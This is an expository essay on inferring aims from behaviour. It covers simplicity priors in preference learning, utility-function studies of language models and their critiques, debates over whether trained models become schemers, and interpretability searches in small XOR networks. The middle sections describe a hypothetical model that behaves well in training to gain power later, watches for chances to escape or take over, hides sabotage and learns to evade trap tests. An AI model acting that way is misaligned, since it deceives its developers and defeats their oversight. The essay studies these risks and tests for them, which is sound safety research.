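Suppose the shortest program for the player's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, and the instruction "apply this planner to this reward" takes 100. No compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding the instruction to it would give a program for the policy shorter than 1,000,000 bits. Suppose also that 200 more bits are enough to turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, for example by adding a zero reward. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,200 bits, which is at most 300 bits more than the shortest compatible pair.

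The proof assumes a language in which such operations add at most a constant c to the length. Description length depends on the language, so someone could design one specifically to make the intended pair a single symbol. But the assumption is reasonable because ordinary programming languages can express "pick the largest" or "reverse the sign" briefly.

By the same reasoning, the intended pair (p, R) and its reversal (−p, −R) differ in length by at most c. Here −p is the planner that reverses the sign of a reward and then applies p, so the two reversals cancel.

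These results are proved, but they do not exclude a prior that overwhelmingly favours the intended pair. Under a prior that halves with each bit, a difference of 300 bits corresponds to odds of 2³⁰⁰ to 1. In a report published by the conference NIPS (2018), one of the paper's reviewers objected that the results mean little without a limit on the constant.

Mindermann and Armstrong's argument also requires the intended pair to be substantially longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, and support this with informal arguments. A realistic planner has to specify every human bias precisely, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about which behaviour is irrational also differ between cultures and individuals, and the same person's can change with the order of the questions.

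The argument about biases is not enough by itself, because the policy already includes everything biased people do. The comparison depends on how many extra bits it takes to say which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. If this takes 5,000 bits, the intended pair is about 1,005,000 bits long, and the prior favours the degenerate pairs by at least about 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ to 1. The disagreements suggest that extra information is needed, though some people may disagree only because they don't know the whole policy. The reviewer who had called this assumption unjustified found the authors' explanation convincing after reading their response.

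Suppose the conjecture is false, and people do consist of a compact reward and a compact planner. The shortest program for the policy might then combine the two, but the degenerate pairs would still be at most c bits longer. The prior might favour the intended pair, though only by an amount that depends on details of the language.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), the online version, considers penalizing slow programs, but this doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Choosing the simplest reward doesn't help either, since no reward is simpler than zero. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and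 another in the rest.

### Same predictions, opposite advice

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this problem with choosing between general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one theory over the other, but this hardly matters, since an engineer could use either.

An assistant may act on the preferences it infers, so it matters which ones it infers. Suppose a computer takes over the losing player's game to help her. If it believes she wants to win, it will play the move with a 60% chance of winning. If it believes she wants to lose, it will blunder. If it believes she wants exactly the moves she makes, it will play the mediocre move, and if it believes she wants nothing, it has no reason to prefer any move.

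Say that the assistant gives a probability q to her wanting to win and 1 − q to her wanting to lose, and that satisfying her is worth 1 and disappointing her −1. The expected value of winning the game for her is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

It should try to win at q = 0.8 and to lose at q = 0.2. Both hypotheses predict the same moves from her, so watching more of her games will never change q.

A commenter on the same post gives a less artificial example. An assistant might decide that a man who drinks coffee every morning would prefer not to, and help him stop. It might also decide that he is making a mistake by not taking heroin, because he would want more if he tried it. Either conclusion can fit everything he does, given a suitable theory of how he is irrational.

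### Assumptions that could help

People infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree about what they are. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about rationality that don't come from observing behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones will be enough.

Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. It excludes the anti-rational planner, because β is positive, but it is too strict for people with systematic biases. A more flexible approach is to learn the planner from tasks with known rewards. For instance, researchers could pay the chess player to win some games and lose others. If her moves change with the payment, she isn't following a fixed list, and the changes show how skilfully she pursues a goal. The researchers can then apply what they learn to games where her goal is unknown.

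This assumes that she wants the money, and that she plans the same way when nobody pays her. If she hated money and always chose the worst way of avoiding it, she would make the same moves. Few people would take that possibility seriously, so the assumption seems modest. Mindermann and Armstrong also see promise in an attempt to start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit a systematically irrational agent.

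Another approach is to examine the agent's decision procedure. In an example from the online appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his confidence. She seems to want money if her decision procedure calculates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, and to want to please Bob if it evaluates his behaviour and calls when she is likely to lose.

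We can learn this from the two procedures only if we know what their variables represent. A label such as "probability of winning" helps in a computer program, but neurons have no labels. Armstrong raises a similar question about simple programs in the comments on his earlier post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. He asks whether a chess program that protects its bishops wants to keep them, or wants to win but has a bug that makes it overvalue them. Another commenter asks what values a retractable pen has, and suggests that for some systems the answer is "none".

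One reviewer complained that the paper contained no experiments with people, and pointed out that existing methods often perform well even though they can't recover the true reward. The second point is fair for tasks such as driving, where experts make few serious mistakes and the goal is fairly clear. It is less reassuring when an assistant is supposed to correct people's mistakes, because the assistant then has to know which actions are mistakes.

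### Utility functions for language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied similar methods to language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

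They then fitted a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model prefers it. In their version, the utility of outcome x varies randomly around a mean μₓ with standard deviation σₓ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

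The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would give 25%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed similar when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options or placed them after long passages of code.

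The most striking results were "exchange rates". For N lives saved in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

and looked for numbers of lives with equal utility. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. These figures are sensitive to the slope. If both countries have a slope of 1, a difference of 2.3 in b gives a rate of 10 to 1. If the slope is 0.5, the same difference gives 100 to 1, so a model that pays little attention to the number of lives can appear to have extreme values.

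If the fit is good, one set of numbers summarizes the choices well. To read those numbers as goals, we also need an assumption about the planner. The formula assumes a planner that tends to pick the option with higher utility, but a planner that tends to pick the lower one gives identical probabilities if the sign of every utility is flipped. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes its assumption about the planner explicit by combining Boltzmann choice with occasional random lapses. This is a reasonable way to allow for errors, but it still assumes that they are random.

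### Changing the question

Some of the apparent preferences depend on the available answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale it chose "No preference" for every pair. (Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings and did not fit utility curves, so the sizes of the preferences aren't directly comparable.)

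One explanation is that GPT-4o values lives equally but has habits for breaking ties when it must choose. Another is that it values them unequally but has learned to give the neutral answer when it can. Each explanation combines a reward with a planner, and both fit the answers on both scales. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny such a preference if asked outright. But the neutral answers undermine the claim that forced choices alone reveal a deep bias.

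A related dispute concerns models that always answer "A", or always "B", regardless of which outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict held-out choices better. This improvement supports averaging, but it doesn't establish that the models are indifferent, because a model with a weak preference and a stronger habit of answering "A" would also produce a 50–50 split.

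Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences survive small changes to the outcomes. If a model prefers a drug that eases an illness to a new park, it should also prefer a drug that cures the illness to the park. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell from one version to the next:

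| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mazeika and colleagues had reported that larger models tend to be more coherent, but the largest of the three models tested was not the most coherent. Three models from one family are a small sample, however. Letting a model reason before answering helped at every size.

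The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because a single small dip among six steps counts as a failure. If each step had an independent 95% chance of being in the right order, a model would pass about 74% of the comparisons, and at 80% it would pass about 26%. But a model that rejected all seven versions every time would also pass, without showing any sensitivity to the improvements. The results are therefore compatible with a low rate of cycles. A utility function may describe most of a model's choices well and still be unreliable for small differences between outcomes.

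*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility, measured in dollars, could reproduce models' average numerical judgements of items with listed prices, and finds that it could not.

### From choices to actions

Even perfectly consistent answers might not influence anything else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models and outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so this part of the earlier work replicated well.

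They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair of entries, one prompt promised an outcome that the model had ranked highly and the other an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of language models judged the entries without seeing the promises. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also tested other changes to the prompt:

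| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Added appeal for effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The comparisons strengthen the first result by showing that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could detect the difference. Preferences may still have a small effect. The models may also have treated the promised funding as fictional, though the harmful outcomes did affect their work. Zhou and Ackerman note that other researchers found closer links between models' preferences and their donation advice or refusals, so the strength of the link may depend on the kind of task.

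Mazeika and colleagues had offered some evidence that models' utilities guide their behaviour. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But these were still questions about preferences, whereas the writing tasks tested whether the preferences affect other work.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that, in larger models, a linear function of the network's internal activity predicted the utilities almost as well as fitting them directly to the choices. The network therefore contains information about the utilities, but it might use this information only to answer questions about preferences. They also fine-tuned a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. But fine-tuning can change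 much else in a network. A more direct test would alter only the activity that encodes the utilities and check whether the model's advice and other work changed to match.

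## Inferring hidden aims in a well-behaved model

The chess player's moves could not show whether she wanted to win. Similarly, a language model's good behaviour throughout training leaves its aims ambiguous. The ambiguity is harder to resolve because a model that understands how its developers train and test it might behave well in order to mislead them.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines developers who reward a model for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, roughly the period over which training rewards its actions. At least three aims would make it a good collector:

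| Aim | Why it leads to collecting coins |
|---|---|
| Gold coins in this episode, as the developers intended | Coins are the aim |
| Reward in this episode | Coins bring reward |
| Something later, such as the most paperclips over all time | Training may change the aims of a model that does badly |

Carlsmith calls a model of the third kind a *schemer* if it behaves well to gain power later. Other writers call this *deceptive alignment*. All three models may collect coins equally well, in which case the training record can't change the odds between them. People on both sides of the dispute have therefore argued from simplicity or from how many models of each kind there could be.

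### The number of goals and the length of each

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form of a counting argument, which is that if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Here the Xs are schemers, because almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whether it concerns paperclips, staples or happiness, while a model that values gold coins or reward for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal.

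Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, borrows an analogy in which God wants people who follow the Bible. There is only one Christ, who shares God's aims exactly. There could be several Luthers, who want to do whatever the Bible tells them and may have learned different ways to identify the Bible. But there could be a huge number of Pascals, whose own aims could be anything and who obey because they fear punishment.

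Hubinger's other argument is about the length of a model's goal. He divides a model into its knowledge of the world, its procedure for pursuing goals, and its goal. Every capable model needs much the same knowledge and procedure, so he compares only the shortest possible versions of the intended goal and a schemer's goal. The intended goal has to specify everything the developers want, so it gets longer as their wishes become more complicated. A schemer's goal can be the shortest long-term goal there is, and it stays the same length however complicated those wishes become.

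To see how number and length interact, suppose each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, as in Solomonoff's prior:

| Intended goal | Goals that lead to scheming | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | One of 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 for scheming |
| 20 bits | 1,024 of 20 bits each | 1,024 to 1 for scheming |
| 5 bits | 1,024 of 20 bits each | 32 to 1 for the intended goal |

One short goal can favour scheming as much as a thousand longer ones. But even many such goals are not enough if the intended goal is much shorter, as in the last row.

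Carlsmith warns against calling schemers simple just because there are many of them. If everyone in a town is equally likely to be the murderer, "a man did it" needs less evidence than "a brown-haired man with a dog did it", but this doesn't make any particular man simpler.

He also doubts that we can infer probabilities directly from counts. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide to where he ate. Training can also strongly favour some goals over others. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each training step could halve the number of candidates, 100 steps would be enough to overcome the difference, and a large training run has far more.

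Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have good reason to think training avoids it. He admits the argument is informal and unprincipled.

Both arguments also depend on scheming being a good strategy. The model must understand its training and have a goal that extends beyond the episode, and good behaviour now must help it achieve that goal later. The last condition is a problem for the argument from length. If training strongly favours short goals, it may keep shortening a schemer's goal even while the schemer behaves well. Good behaviour would then not protect the goal, so the model would have less reason to scheme.

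The argument from length also has the odd implication that a model trained only on collecting coins might end up with the goal "maximize hydrogen", if that happened to be the shortest long-term goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and in most stories about schemers, their goals have some connection to their training.

### What a schemer saves and what it spends

Carlsmith roughly estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by not storing the intended aim. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. A typical concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the network.

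Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. It could save only on the connection between that concept and its aims, which we might picture as a pointer to an entry in a database. If the network had 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a quadrillion), 50 bits could point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

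How much a 50-bit advantage matters depends on why training would favour short goals. If a short goal helps only by freeing parameters for other work, the advantage is negligible. But if training halves a solution's probability for each extra bit, a goal that is 50 bits shorter is about a quadrillion times more likely. Carlsmith finds the explanation based on freeing parameters more convincing. Experiments with small networks do show a steep preference for simple functions, but they measured the networks' outputs, not their goals. That preference may succeed because patterns in the world tend to be simple. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning does not carry over easily to goals, since there is no true goal for a model to discover.

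Scheming also requires extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and keep checking whether it could now escape or take over without falling into a trap. If it sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to hide that too. Carlsmith supposes that a network can perform 10,000 steps of reasoning in sequence on each input, and that deciding to behave well takes ten of them. That uses 0.1% of the available steps before the model starts its task, whereas a simpler goal saved at most 0.0001% of the parameters.

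Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the shorter goal. This comparison is uncertain because we don't know how to weigh steps of reasoning against parameters. A model might also reason about its strategy while working on the task, or store the conclusion so it doesn't have to work it out each time. Carlsmith acknowledges these problems, and thinks the advantage and the disadvantage could both be too small to matter in a real training run.

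Hubinger agrees that schemers would be slower, but doubts that developers can favour fast models without hurting performance. He cites a translation experiment with language models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data. He thinks this is because real-world data come from simple processes rather than fast ones. But the smallest models also have the fewest parameters, so the result could equally be evidence against favouring simplicity as measured by parameter count.

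### Does counting prove too much?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on new data. One example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to most other problems, yet networks learn to add.

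Networks that fail on new data exist, and training could reach them. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were often close to those of a normally trained network, which got 98.5% of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Treating the six faces of a die as equally likely gives the right answer, but if we treat all its orientations in space as equally likely, we should expect it to come to rest on a corner.

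In the comments on the essay, critics reply that it counts the wrong things. The experiments with random weights found that a simple function corresponds to many more settings of a network's weights than a complicated one. Counting weight settings would therefore predict that networks generalize, so the failure of the essay's count doesn't discredit this one. This is a good reply, but it also undermines the original argument about schemers, which relied on counting goals. Repairing that argument would require knowing how many weight settings produce each aim, which nobody has measured.

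Another commenter argues that counting possible goals and measuring the length of their descriptions are two ways of making the same comparison. "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and if random bits fill the blank, the result could be any of a huge number of goals. This is right if training fills the blank at random. If training tends to fill it with something related to the task, we still need to know which goals training tends to produce.

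Belrose and Pope also parody the argument from length. In this parody, an overfitted network could give the same answer to every problem outside its training set, which is simpler than adding, so training should prefer overfitting. This parody is less successful, because a program that adds correctly on exactly 992 problems must specify which ones they are. Unless the problems follow some pattern, picking out 992 from 100 million takes about 18,000 bits. A program that always adds doesn't need this information, so it is much shorter.

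Success on new data isn't evidence against scheming either, because a schemer would also want to answer new addition problems correctly. The same commenters disagreed about a network trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The network learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. One commenter took this as evidence that a little extra data leads networks to the intended goal, even though countless strange rules would also fit the data. Another replied that a schemer would perform well after any such correction, whatever its goal, and that a small game-playing network can't scheme. The example is some reassurance that simple mistakes in learning a goal can be fixed, but it isn't evidence about schemers.

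Simplicity can also count against scheming. Belrose and Pope point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly. A schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically when it saw subtle signs that it could escape. This is relevant but only a tendency, since language models also learn to respond to small changes such as the word "not" in a sentence.

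Their deeper objection to counting goals is that a network may not store a goal in any separate place. It may instead have many habits for different situations, which people summarize as a goal. Even an explicit internal score may not describe what a system does. For example, a hospital's planning system might generate many plans and choose the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it would not necessarily plot to prevent lawsuits.

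Hubinger doesn't expect real models to divide neatly into knowledge, procedure and goal, but he thinks his conclusions would still hold. That claim needs an argument, because if a network has only a tangle of habits, it has no separate goal, and the number and lengths of possible goals describe a part it lacks.

### Motives from selection and from characters

More recent accounts begin with the training process instead of the space of possible goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that we should expect a model to have motives that cause it to behave in ways that get those motives selected in training. For example, a motive to annoy users would lead to low reward, so training would tend to remove it.

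This principle assumes nothing about simplicity, so it gives us no way to choose between motives that lead to equally good behaviour, which may include reward-seeking, scheming or a mixture of habits. For that we need a prior, which might come from simplicity or from something else, and one comment on the proposal calls for more work on this. The choice of prior matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains, models that behave identically in training may behave very differently once people use them. The paper adds that the account leaves out how a model's motives might change when the model reflects on them.

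An earlier argument by Hubinger also concerns the training process. Early in training, a model might have a rough goal, such as getting gold coins, and later learn how its training works. Correcting the goal to match what the developers want could take many small changes, but extending it from coins in this episode to coins for all time might take just one. That change would immediately give the model a reason to do whatever training rewards. Here "simple" means close to the existing model, whereas in his argument about length it meant that the finished goal was short. Carlsmith questions whether training could make such a change gradually, with each small step improving the reward.

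Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to imitate many characters in order to predict text, and that training it to be an assistant then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, researchers would look for a model's aims in the character it is playing.

This account makes a different assumption about simplicity, that a character the model can already play is easy to select, however long its description would be from scratch. That assumption fits the findings on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning seemed to use directions already in the model. The account also needs one fewer component if the network has no aims of its own behind the character's. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

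A prior might come from the training text. If that text contained 100 sincere assistants for every one who was secretly plotting, and later training favoured both equally, the odds would be 100 to 1 for sincerity. These odds would come from counting characters in the text, much as one might count machines from a production line. But training may not select characters in proportion to how often they appear, and long training on rewarded tasks might produce motives that no character had.

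*From personas to intentions* makes the related criticism that most existing research on characters describes how models behave but doesn't look for evidence that could distinguish between rival motives. Training could improve a model's scores on safety tests without changing its underlying motives.

### Evidence that could change the odds

Estimates of the probability of scheming vary widely. Carlsmith gives about 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than a human and understands its situation. Wheaton gives his estimate in the title of his essay, *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, and Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1% or less. These estimates rest on different assumptions, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, 25% and 0.1% are odds of 1 to 3 and 1 to 999, which differ by a factor of 333.

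The arguments can show at most that scheming is worth testing for. None of them supports a precise figure. The counting argument needs a rule for weighting the things it counts. The length argument needs a language in which to measure length, and a measured link between length and training. The selection principle allows several motives. Hubinger says that the size of the gap is unknown, and that overcoming a default preference for scheming might take 10 or 10,000 bits of extra pressure.

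One test is to give the model an apparent opportunity to misbehave without getting caught. Suppose the odds of scheming are 1 to 3, and a schemer would take each such opportunity 30% of the time, while a model with the intended aims never would. If the model declines ten independent opportunities, the probability of scheming falls from 25% to about 0.9%. If a schemer is good at recognizing traps and takes each opportunity only 1% of the time, the probability falls only to about 23%. The opportunities may not be independent, since a model that recognizes one trap will probably recognize others like it.

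Hubinger expects such traps to catch some early schemers but to stop working as models become more capable. He also warns against training a model not to fall for the trap, because this may teach it to be more careful rather than change its aim. In theory, a network can also contain a trigger that no practical number of queries would reveal. If only one particular 20-digit number set off the bad behaviour, trying every such number at a million per second would take about three million years.

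A more informative test would change something that matters to one aim but not to another. In the example of the coins, the three models should respond differently if their beliefs change:

| What the model comes to believe | Intended aim | Seeks reward | Protects another aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver coins now bring reward and gold ones don't | Collects gold | Collects silver | Collects silver |
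| Gold still brings reward, but nobody can change the model or switch it off | Collects gold | Collects gold | Pursues its other aim |

If a model kept collecting gold in both cases, that would be evidence that it has the intended aim. These predictions assume a single motive, though, and Carlsmith and Hubinger both allow that real models may have mixed motives. A capable model's beliefs are also hard to change. If developers merely tell a schemer that nobody can switch it off, it may suspect a test and keep collecting gold.

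Evidence from inside the network could help with this. If researchers could find the internal activity that represents the model's expectations about its future, they could alter it directly and see whether the model's behaviour changed. Hubinger considers better tools for looking inside networks the most important need in this area. He mentions that researchers have found a gold-coin detector connected to the choice of actions in a game-playing network. But all three models in the table would need such a detector, so finding one doesn't show whether coins are the aim or a means to something else.

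Researchers can test their tools on models they have deliberately trained to have a hidden aim, because they then know the right answer. They can compare how often people find the aim from conversations alone with how often they find it when they can also examine the network's internals. A tool that passes this test may still miss an aim that arises unintentionally, since nobody knows in advance what such an aim would look like inside the network.

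## Which circuit computes a known function

A simple logical function is much easier to look for inside a network than a hidden aim. Researchers can train a tiny network to compute such a function, read all its weights, run it on every input and change any part of it. If seeing inside a network makes a simplicity prior unnecessary, it should do so in this case.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tried this with exclusive-or (XOR), which equals 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two of the many formulas for it are

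(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both circuits give the same output for all four inputs, so the network's behaviour cannot show which one it uses. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it is small enough to search exhaustively.

### Two ways to search a small network

A *circuit-first* search looks for where the computation happens, then for what it is. Méloux and colleagues deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and ran what was left. A circuit passed if its *circuit error*, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the whole network's, was zero. They then tried to read each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate. A reading is *consistent* if translating the neuron's activity into 0 or 1 always gives the same result as applying the gate to the translated activity of the neurons that feed it.

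An *algorithm-first* search starts with a formula and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate results. To test whether a neuron holds "A or B" in the first formula, a researcher runs the network with A = 1 and B = 0 and records the neuron's activity. She then runs the network with both inputs at 0, but swaps in the recorded value for that neuron. In the formula, "A or B" is now 1 while "A and B" is still 0, so the output should change from 0 to 1. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps, over all pairs of inputs, for which the network and the formula give the same output. Méloux and colleagues required an accuracy of 100%.

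The circuit-first search found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Each had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total. For the algorithm-first search they tried only two formulas, and found 159 ways to map them onto the network that passed every swap, including some for each formula. (They counted only "minimal" mappings, so that nested versions of the same mapping did not inflate the total.)

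A second XOR network in their appendix shows where so many interpretations come from. One of its neurons had three levels of activity, and an analyst who wants to read it as a logic gate has to draw a line somewhere between them:

| | Both inputs 0 | One input 1 | Both inputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activity | High | Medium | Low |
| Reading with a low line ("not both") | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reading with a high line ("neither") | 1 | 0 | 0 |

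Another neuron had the same pattern. The analyst can read either neuron as "not both", as long as she reads the other as "neither". Similar choices for later neurons give this circuit 24 interpretations, and the network's 59 perfect circuits have 114,230 in total.

The swap test does much better in this network. Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, and only four passed, with 12 mappings. In all 12, the same neuron holds "A and B" or its opposite, so the swaps identify which neuron means "not both". The four formulas amount to two, because each has a twin that differs only in how the "nots" are arranged. The test doesn't determine whether the network computes "A or B" once or twice, or which of two neurons does it.

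Interventions therefore removed most of the ambiguity, though the two searches count different things, so their totals aren't strictly comparable. The network with 159 mappings was also unusual, since networks of this size averaged about 10.

### Larger networks and more tasks

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which a search found nothing. The circuit count is too low because Méloux and colleagues only had time to test circuits that leave out at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

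Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. The numbers fell as the tasks increased from one to four, with no clear change after that, probably because a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, which is mildly encouraging, but they are also very large, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Adding noise to the inputs during training did not leave a single explanation. It cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

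Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 perfect circuits if it has any. The problem therefore persists on a more realistic task, though the part they searched was still tiny.

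### Choosing the sparsest circuit

Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts can still leave the algorithm undetermined. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. The circuit with 24 interpretations was already among the 12 sparsest in its network. The smallest network for a function can be unique in theory, but this does not help because a trained network is rarely the smallest.

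A circuit that still computes the function after we remove the rest of the network is sufficient, but the intact network may not rely on it alone. Suppose a network computes XOR by two separate routes, one with four neurons and one with five, and outputs 1 if either route does. Each route computes XOR by itself. If we prefer sparse circuits, we will choose the four-neuron route, but the network has both. We can detect both without any prior by disabling each route in turn and then both together.

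An explanation may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. They compare choosing between explanations to choosing between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

The pragmatic view is reasonable when the rival explanations predict the same result for every intervention we might make on the network. Often they don't, and an explanation that predicts well on the tested inputs may fail for the intervention that matters. For example, an engineer who wants to stop the two-route network from computing XOR, and believes that the four-neuron circuit is the whole explanation, will remove that circuit and find that the network still computes XOR.

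### Maps that make any algorithm fit

To use the swap test, we must know where to find each intermediate result. In the XOR network, a result sat in particular neurons, but larger networks often spread one result over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activity into a new set of numbers. They swap some of the new numbers and convert back. If the network then behaves as the algorithm predicts, they call the algorithm a *causal abstraction* of the network.

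Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the axes along which they measure activity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this limit. They proved that for any network that solves a task, and any algorithm for the same task, some map makes the algorithm fit perfectly. The proof needs four more conditions:

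- The possible inputs can be listed, as they can for text or digital images.
- Every input produces different activity in every layer.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

XOR illustrates why this works. If each of the four inputs produces a different pattern in a hidden layer, the map can be a lookup table that converts each pattern into the values the algorithm would compute for that input. For example, it can convert the pattern for A = 1 and B = 0 into "A or B is 1". A swap may require a combination that no input produces, such as "A or B" being 0 while "A and B" is 1. The table can convert this combination into any hidden pattern that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The map is then doing the algorithm's computation itself, so its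 success is no evidence of how the network works.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training could find one. They used small language models from the Pythia family and prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm first works out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly while their weights were still random and they couldn't do the task at all. After training, the fit was worse for the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

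With a linear map, the fit improved during training roughly as the model's performance did. We would expect a good test to behave this way, and Sutter and colleagues say it inclines them towards linear maps, but they could not formalise the intuition. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the map too may partly learn the task.

The choice of map can also change which layers researchers think hold a network's intermediate results. In a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike in the same way, these results seemed hard to find in the third layer when researchers used a linear map. The difference between layers disappeared when they used a non-linear map.

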